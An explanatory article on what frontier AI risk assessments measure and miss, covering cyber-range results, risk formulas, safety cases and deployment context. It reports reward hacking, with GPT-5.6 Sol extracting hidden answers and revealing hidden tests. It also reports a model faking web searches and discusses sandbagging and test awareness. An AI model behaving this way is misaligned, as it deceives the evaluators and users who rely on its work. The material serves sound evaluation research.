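# What frontier AI risk assessments cover: fixed test scenarios, deployment, organisations and long-run risk

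## What a frontier AI risk assessment measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A few companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before releasing a new model, they usually carry out a risk assessment, which centres on tests of what the model can do in a few areas where its abilities could help cause a catastrophe.

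In this field, a hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can break into computer networks. Harm is the resulting damage, such as a hospital turning patients away because its systems are down. Risk combines the chance that a hazard leads to harm with the size of that harm. A very capable model on a locked machine that nobody can reach is therefore a large hazard but a small risk. If that model goes on sale to everyone, the risk grows even though the hazard stays the same.

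Most frontier tests measure the hazard. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, defines evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Evaluators usually use fixed test scenarios, which means they set the task, the environment and the scoring rule beforehand and reuse them across models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers state these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. Much of the dispute over frontier assessments is about their scope, meaning the harms, settings, actors and time span that an assessment is meant to cover.

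### From a domain to a decision

An assessment starts with choosing a domain. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), safety frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines; the damage could be very large, for instance tens of billions of dollars; a credible path leads to it; and it could be sudden or irreversible. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour, including AI systems that automate AI research, all fit this description. Harms that build up slowly usually fail the last condition. The Forum points out that many developers also keep wider risk policies, and describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for extreme cases.

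The next step is a threat model, which describes who might do what with the AI model and how that would lead to harm. Analysts start from a catastrophe and ask how a model could help cause it, or start from the model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The threat model should be specific. For example, it should distinguish people of low or moderate skill making a known chemical weapon from experts designing a new one.

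Evaluators then build tasks, and the Forum's report on capability assessments describes three ways of using them. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. This takes few resources and is often enough for a weaker model. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that the experts think attackers need but lack. A threat simulation runs through a long stretch of the scenario, ideally with one group that has the model and another that does not.

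The choice of what to measure can change an assessment's conclusion. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the work, so writing a protocol was evidently not the only obstacle.

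Evaluators want the model's best performance on every task, since a model that fails in a weak test set-up may later succeed for a user who tries harder. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation, and it involves good tools, generous computing budgets and repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also has developers' cyber filters switched off during its cyber tests to see the most a model can do. AISI acknowledges that the public never gets the models without these filters.

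The developer then compares the result with its threshold, but the two are rarely in the same units. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies, quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon of mass destruction. No test gives a number for that ability. xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks for the comparison, while Microsoft sorts models into qualitative levels from low to critical.

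Developers also have to choose a baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice in biology compared with the tools available in 2021. A developer could instead compare it with whatever is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage to less careful rivals, while one that moves with the market lets the accepted level of danger rise over time.

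A developer can release a model below the threshold without extra measures. For a model above it, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or continue training it. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, regardless of release plans.

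### One test followed through

AISI's best-known cyber test shows how much each step matters. The institute used to rely on adapted capture-the-flag challenges, short security puzzles in which the player finds a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker has to get past. AISI wanted tasks based on a model of the risk, so it began to build cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that experts build with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. The intruder already has access when the attack begins.

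The range called The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. It has 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the scoring: that paper groups the steps into nine milestones and tracks how far a model gets along them, over repeated independent runs with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and the budget caps how much the model may read and write.)

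In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that ability can jump without a new model release. This complicates any assessment that treats a model as one fixed thing.

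With only 10 attempts, a standard binomial calculation shows that 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the doubling, on its own, could be luck. Real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

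AISI's posts on The Last Ones don't compare the results with any company's threshold, but results from a later range, Zero Energy, have been compared with one. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in all 23 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026), researchers took this as support for the conclusion that both models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security. That conclusion still takes judgement, because the network had no active defenders and a configuration error started the models further inside it than AISI had intended.

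The developer controls a model's release. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint went to partners as well as to AISI, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A score of "6 of 10" means that one checkpoint, working under instruction with a stated budget, took over one undefended network in six of ten attempts. The risk of a real attack is roughly the chance that somebody tries, times the chance that they can get a capable model to help, times the chance that the attack succeeds against the defences it meets, times the damage. The score is evidence only about the chance of success against an undefended network.

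The score does not account for who is using the model. CSIS recommends that every result name the actor and what that actor already has, because the same model gives very different help to a novice, a trained expert and a state. The score also leaves out opponents. AISI notes that The Last Ones lacks active defenders and defensive tools and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, although Ghanem had listed defensive tooling among the aims of range-building more than a year earlier. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. Nor does the score reflect supervision by the company that deploys a model, which can monitor its use and block requests. AISI had also told the model to attack, so the result does not show whether it would do so unasked.

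Some of these gaps may make the test understate the risk. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI's Zero Energy test did not include a human expert steering the model, and such an expert might well have improved the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

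### Why developers chose this design in 2023

The first safety frameworks appeared in the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Both companies had to plan for harms that had not happened. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody had such records for AI-assisted weapons. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk estimates in the field are still mostly qualitative. A company can partly avoid this problem by promising to take a certain measure if a test shows that a model has a certain ability. It can make that promise without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

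Evaluators can also run the test before release, which matters for harms that no one can undo afterwards, and they can repeat it. AISI keeps a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks and caps each at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. In February 2026, it used this suite to estimate that the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months. The cap makes results easier to compare but causes them to understate what the models can do, and even with the cap, the newest models have come close to the top of the suite.

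Lastly, outsiders can hold a company to its promise. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR found nine elements that recur across these frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or external oversight | 12 |
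| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to elicit full capabilities | 7 |

The weakest of the nine elements is the commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, which five of the twelve frameworks lack. Scores depend most on this element, and a threshold offers little protection if the test behind it understates what the model can do. The threat models are more uniform. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common, though Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, and Cohere and NVIDIA include unlawful discrimination. None of the nine elements is devoted to the circumstances in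 which people use a model, but NVIDIA ties its risk categories to the intended use and the degree of autonomy.

Four kinds of risk lie at the edge of this scope or beyond it, and their coverage is in dispute. The first is harm to the people who use AI systems. The second is organisational risk, which comes from how a developer or customer decides, staffs, configures, reports and learns. The third is risk from the deployment context, meaning the users, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings in which a model runs. The same model can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. The fourth is long-run risk, which builds up over many releases or years and would not be visible in any single release.

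## The argument that fixed test scenarios leave risks out

The case against relying on fixed test scenarios has four premises:

1. Assessments infer risk from scores on scenarios that evaluators chose in advance.
2. Risk also depends on how many people can reach the model, which safeguards surround it, who uses it and how the institutions around it behave.
3. These factors can change while the score stays the same.
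4. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of.

If all four hold, a score alone can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. This doesn't mean that scores are useless or that they mislead most of the time.

### How well the premises hold up

Most published work infers risk from capability scores. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should estimate the amount of harm and its likelihood.

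Evaluators seldom rely on a score alone. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because of its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated this at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also considered whether the model had new kinds of access, a new architecture or new training incentives that might matter for risk, and found none. There is no settled way to combine scores with this kind of judgement, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found little guidance on fitting test results into a wider model of risk.

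The second premise follows from the definition of risk as the likelihood and size of harm, since a capability score bears on only part of the likelihood and not on the size. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the most extreme harms depend on the actions a system may take, the people using it and the safeguards around it, as well as on its abilities. Yet according to Ziosi and colleagues, many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover access and deployment context less systematically.

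These other factors aren't independent of the score. Under a safety framework, a high score triggers stronger safeguards, and a more capable model probably attracts more users, including criminals. But the argument depends only on the same score being compatible with very different levels of exposure and protection. OpenAI's own data support this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. For the typical kind, the rate changed more while one model was in service than when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions while they were in service, so users' behaviour can't explain all of the change. This hardly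 weakens the point, because standing instructions are part of the context too. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, replacing the model made the bigger difference.

Evaluators generally test only for problems they foresee, so they can miss others. GPT-5.1, for example, was released with a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking: it used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI had not been tracking this kind of behaviour. Listing more risks helps only to a degree. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't, and they add that databases of past incidents may favour events that drew publicity. Military planners had a similar difficulty when they sized their forces using point scenarios, each of which described a single war in full detail.

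Williams and colleagues also tested the conclusion fairly directly. OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include results on real user requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers checked whether these results predicted which kinds of prohibited output would become more or less common after release. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers also tried an alternative method, in which they took recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. This method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

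This is good evidence that hard cases are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in everyday use. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they studied ordinary misbehaviour, so the result applies only loosely to catastrophes. For GPT-5.4, their method did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, and it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

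Tests can also overstate danger: AI helped novices write virus protocols, but made no significant difference in the laboratory trial.

### Frequency, probability and loss

Researchers who put numbers on AI risk often break it into three quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the frequency with which a chain of events starts, the probability that the chain runs its course, and the harm that results. Adding up over all scenarios gives:

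R = Σₛ fₛ × P(harmₛ | C, Xₛ) × Lₛ

Here s is a scenario, fₛ is the number of times it starts in a year, and Lₛ is the loss if harm follows. The middle term is the probability of harm given the model's capability C and the context Xₛ, which covers users, tools, safeguards and defenders. R is the expected loss per year. A capability evaluation provides evidence about C, but only for the scenarios evaluators picked.

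*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same scheme to cyberattacks and splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It separates three ways AI could increase the risk, of which a cyber range tests only the first. Attacks could succeed more often, which raises P. Attackers could launch more attacks, which raises f. They could also target larger and better-defended victims, which raises L.

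Fixed test scenarios can leave out risks that matter. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can help attackers cripple a large company, but not whether an AI agent doing office work might wreck a small firm's records.

| Invented scenario | Starts per year | Probability of harm | Loss ($ million) | Expected loss per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a large company (tested) | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 |
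| Agent wrecks a small firm's records (untested) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

The total is 11, so the test covered one-eleventh of the risk. Even if safeguards stopped the attack altogether, the expected loss would only fall from 11 to 10.

The score can also rise while the risk falls. Suppose a new model doubles the attack's chance of success to 0.002, but the developer sells it only to vetted customers and attempts drop from ten a year to one. The attack's contribution then falls from 1 to 0.2.

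A defender of current frameworks could fairly object to the example's numbers, because developers designed these frameworks for very large losses. If the attack caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, it would contribute 100 out of a total risk of 110, and the test would cover about 91% of the risk. The example shows that a test can miss most of the risk, but nobody has the figures needed to work out how much real tests miss.

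Researchers disagree about whether to attempt such figures. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose a verbal threshold because nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than the field has. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues for numbers because a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong, and therefore less useful for improving the risk model. Both points seem right. The formula is useful for finding out what an assessment has left out, but it is not yet a good basis for deciding whether to release an AI model.

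Adding up scenarios gives the correct average even when they are linked, but it doesn't show the chance that many go wrong in the same year, for instance because thousands of firms rely on one model. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for leaving out dependencies between events. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against trying to fit every route to catastrophe into a single equation. Slowly growing dependence on AI, for example, has no obvious starting event to count.

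### If the model cannot do it, context hardly matters

Developers have a strong reply to much of this, called the inability argument. If a model can't do something dangerous even when evaluators try hard to make it, deploying it carelessly is about as safe as deploying it carefully. Goemans and colleagues define the argument as the claim that a system is not capable of something "even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard, that the model should be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power.

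The argument usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* describes a process in which a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways a user or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail to cause the harm. Evaluators train the model on those tasks and find that it still fails. They must also show that the training was good enough to bring out any ability the model had, and that the model won't acquire the ability later, during use.

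In the formula, this means that P is close to zero in every context, so the frequency, the loss and everything else about exposure, actors or institutions hardly matter. That is why the reply is such a strong answer to the claim that scores ignore context.

However, a success rate close to zero is hard to establish. If a model fails in all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, by the standard binomial calculation. Lowering that limit to 0.001, the figure in the invented example, would take about 3,700 failures in a row. Evaluators can reduce this problem by scoring partial progress, since a model that never gets past the early steps of an attack is probably a long way from finishing it.

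The reply also works only for models that fail the tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that models lack dangerous abilities, and that later ones would have to argue that those abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. In cyber security, the two GPT-6 models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run already need the later kind of argument.

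For models that do fail, the argument holds only if the test is no harder than the real task, the model makes a full effort, and the evaluators have foreseen the hazard.

### Matching the test to the task

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only when the test is no harder than causing the harm. Someone who fails a driving test on an icy mountain road may still manage well in a car park. Goemans and colleagues apply this principle by starting with the easiest ways to do damage. For example, they propose testing whether a model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that can't help with that is unlikely to help with a sophisticated attack. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones also fits the principle, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a similar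 network with defenders.

But a test that leaves out defenders can still be harder than real life in other ways, for instance if the model has no human partner or must answer in an awkward format. The model may then fail for reasons that wouldn't hold back an attacker.

So the condition depends on a more basic one, that the test measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists call this construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and about a fifth required answers in formats that can themselves cause a model to make mistakes. In one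 of the review's examples, a mathematics exam bars calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

These figures cover published academic benchmarks, and the private tests that developers and AISI run may be better or worse. Reviewers who coded the same paper also agreed only moderately. Even so, a reader who knows only that a model failed a benchmark often has no published reason to think it would also fail the real task.

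Models also soon pass easy tests. Every test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which evaluators can no longer use it to tell models apart or point to failures. METR had this problem in June 2026 with its time-horizon suite, a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR treated those runs.

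| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three robust, and the figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts the suite. The standard rule, which counts a cheating run as a failure, gives the weakest support for an argument that a model lacks an ability. A model that cheats has not shown that it was unable to find the answer honestly, so the rule may understate its ability. Leaving the runs out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

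METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This forecast may well be sound, but the fixed test no longer contributed much to it.

### Full effort and test awareness

When a model fails a test, evaluators have to rule out that it could have done better. It may have failed because of a poor set-up or because it was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on AI systems that might covertly pursue goals their developers never intended, notes that people can train a model to sandbag. To sandbag selectively of its own accord, a model has to recognise when it is being tested.

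Today's models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The paper also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of explicit remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

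Williams and colleagues found an even larger gap with GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Simple cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py, made the tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

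A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or perform worse because of it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. In the OpenAI study, the model dwelt on the oversight process in its private reasoning in 62% to 76% of runs in tests of its behaviour, compared with under 1% in some tests of ability and 0.12% of real conversations. The inability argument relies on tests of ability, so the high rates in behaviour tests affect it only indirectly. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that a model is well behaved.

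*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. Developers who monitor only what a model says will also miss some of this awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mentioned testing about as often in tests as in ordinary use, except in one set of tests. The report adds that a model's silence doesn't prove it is unaware of being tested.

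On balance, evaluators can no longer assume without argument that a model is trying its hardest on a test. There is little evidence that current frontier models hold back on dangerous-capability tests, but strong evidence that they could tell which tests to hold back on. To counter this, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends training the model on correct solutions to very similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to feign failure on new ones. This works best for short questions with clear answers. In a long task with many steps, the model soon reaches situations unlike its training examples. Training on one method of solving a problem can also hide a model's skill at another.

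### Hazards that nobody listed

Even a well-matched test run with full effort covers only the hazards evaluators have listed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this in their safety case template. They separate conventional cyberattacks, which evaluators can list and test, from novel ones, which evaluators may not be able to foresee. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case if new risks emerge, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. These measures depend on the developer's conduct and don't show that the model is incapable of such attacks, so assessing the risks that tests miss also means assessing the developer.

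A partial answer to this argument is that a model that fails at the easiest harmful tasks probably can't manage an unusual one that nobody thought of either. That was convincing when models were generally weak. It is less convincing for a model that fails one kind of test but does expert work in other fields, because an unforeseen danger might draw on its strengths. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangerous abilities is complete, and suggests that some abilities may appear only when a model interacts with millions of people and other AI systems.

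Sampling real use can catch some hazards without a list of what to look for. When Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit over simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found the behaviour before release. The audit was retrospective, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. It still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations in real use of GPT-5.4. The method is much less likely to catch rare failures. A sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in every 10 million.

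### What would be lost without fixed tests

A second, separate defence of fixed tests is that they make models comparable and produce results that developers find hard to dismiss. A developer that dislikes an estimate of total risk can revise it by assuming fewer attackers, better defences or a smaller loss, and each assumption may be reasonable. It has much less room to revise a test result if it has said in advance which task, environment and scoring rule will count. Estimates of how quickly AI abilities double also depend on evaluators using the same tasks over time.

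Test results are less comparable than they appear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that small differences in prompts and set-up can change results a great deal. In the study by Li and colleagues, the seemingly minor choice of which company's models the real conversations came from was enough to change the ranking of the models being compared. METR's own scoring rule could have given GPT-5.6 Sol a single figure of 11.3 hours, but readers know not to trust that number because METR published the alternatives beside it.

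Still, dropping fixed tests would remove a good deal of useful evidence, especially about rare and severe harms. It would be dangerous to wait for a competent would-be bioterrorist to use a model before learning how it responds, and as the sampling arithmetic shows, replaying ordinary conversations would probably never produce such a case. Williams and colleagues, whose results are the most damaging to fixed prompts, call traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing and for these extreme cases.

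Outside scrutiny would also become harder. AISI or a university can run a fixed test on any model it can access, but the best forecasts of everyday misbehaviour need private conversation logs, which only the developer has. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Their estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. WildChat is useful, but it covers only chat, and nobody has yet validated a public substitute for agents that edit files and run commands.

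A broader assessment can keep some of the discipline of a fixed test. Williams and colleagues froze their grading instructions, recorded their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real-world measurements, and then graded real user conversations in the same way. This let them discover that one of their forecasts was wrong by a factor of 21.

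## Deployment context and what it adds to a model's risk

A broader assessment has to describe what surrounds a model as well as how the model scored. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) takes its definition of context from an international usability standard. The definition covers the users, their goals, tasks and resources, and the technical, physical, social and organisational environment. Almost anything could fit that definition, but five parts of the context matter most for estimating an AI model's risk.

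| Part of the context | Example of a change | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users' skill and intent | An expert replaces a novice | An expert who means harm succeeds more often; an honest one catches more of the model's mistakes |
| Tools and permissions | An agent that could only read files can now delete them | A mistake that would have been bad advice becomes lost data |
| Monitoring | A monitor can pause the agent, where staff used to read the log next day | More attempts end before they do damage |
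| Surrounding defences | The target keeps backups and checks outside code | Fewer of the remaining attempts succeed, and those that do cost less |
| Scale | The agent does a million tasks a year, up from a thousand | The chance of harm per task is the same, but there are more harmful events |

Suppose an agent tries something outside its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks. Monitoring stops 90% of these attempts, and the target's defences stop 80% of the rest. The probability of harm per task is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 20 harmful events in a million tasks. Removing the monitoring would raise this to 200, as would keeping it and running ten times as many tasks. If the agent could not reach the target, there would be no harmful events by this route. The model and its score on any fixed test would be the same in every case.

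The calculation assumes that defences work as well on the attempts the monitor misses as on any others. That is probably optimistic, because the missed attempts tend to be subtler. If defences stopped only 40% of them, there would be 60 harmful events instead of 20.

Copying a model to another computer copies its capabilities but not its deployment context. Tools make this distinction less clear, since a model that can run code can do more than one that can't. A workable rule is to count skill with a tool as capability and access to the tool as context.

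Deployment context covers more than misuse, which concerns only whether the user intends to do harm with the model. A context can be dangerous without any misuse, for instance if an honest clerk gives an agent access to the payroll and the agent misreads an instruction. Context also affects the risk from misuse, since a criminal is less of a threat with a closely monitored account than with a private copy of the model.

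Internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in-house, often before release, carries different risks from public deployment. The users are skilled and mostly well-meaning, which makes misuse less likely. But their agents may have access to source code, passwords and computing clusters that customers' agents cannot reach, and the safeguards planned for the public version may not exist yet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An assessment done only at the point of public release comes too late for these risks.

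### The same model in different hands

A laboratory trial with 153 participants suggests that novices may get much less out of a model than its test scores imply (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the frontier models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

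Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for this comparison to be conclusive. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling of the chance of success. People with AI also got further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The fairest reading seems to be that models of mid-2025 gave a small benefit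 of uncertain size, which does not apply to today's models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results comes from users' lack of skill. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

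But the models' capabilities also fell short. In the molecular cloning task, they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The trial had no group of experts using the same models, so it can't separate the two explanations. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, though they might have if too little use had been the only problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because others may build tools that make the models easier for novices to use.

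*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial from February 2026, compared models alone with people using them on the same ten medical scenarios. The 1,298 participants, all members of the public, were asked what was wrong and what to do about it. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as seeking urgent care, in 56.3% of cases, compared with under 44.2% for people using them. People with a model did no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked.

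The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026). *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the underlying problem the preformulation gap, meaning the difference between the orderly summary in a test case and the jumble of symptoms and worries that a patient brings. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

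The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were already old when the results came out, and newer models may be better at asking questions. The user's training also seems to help. In a trial of 68 medical students described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with AI chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The cases differed from those in the public trial, so the contrast between students and the public is only suggestive.

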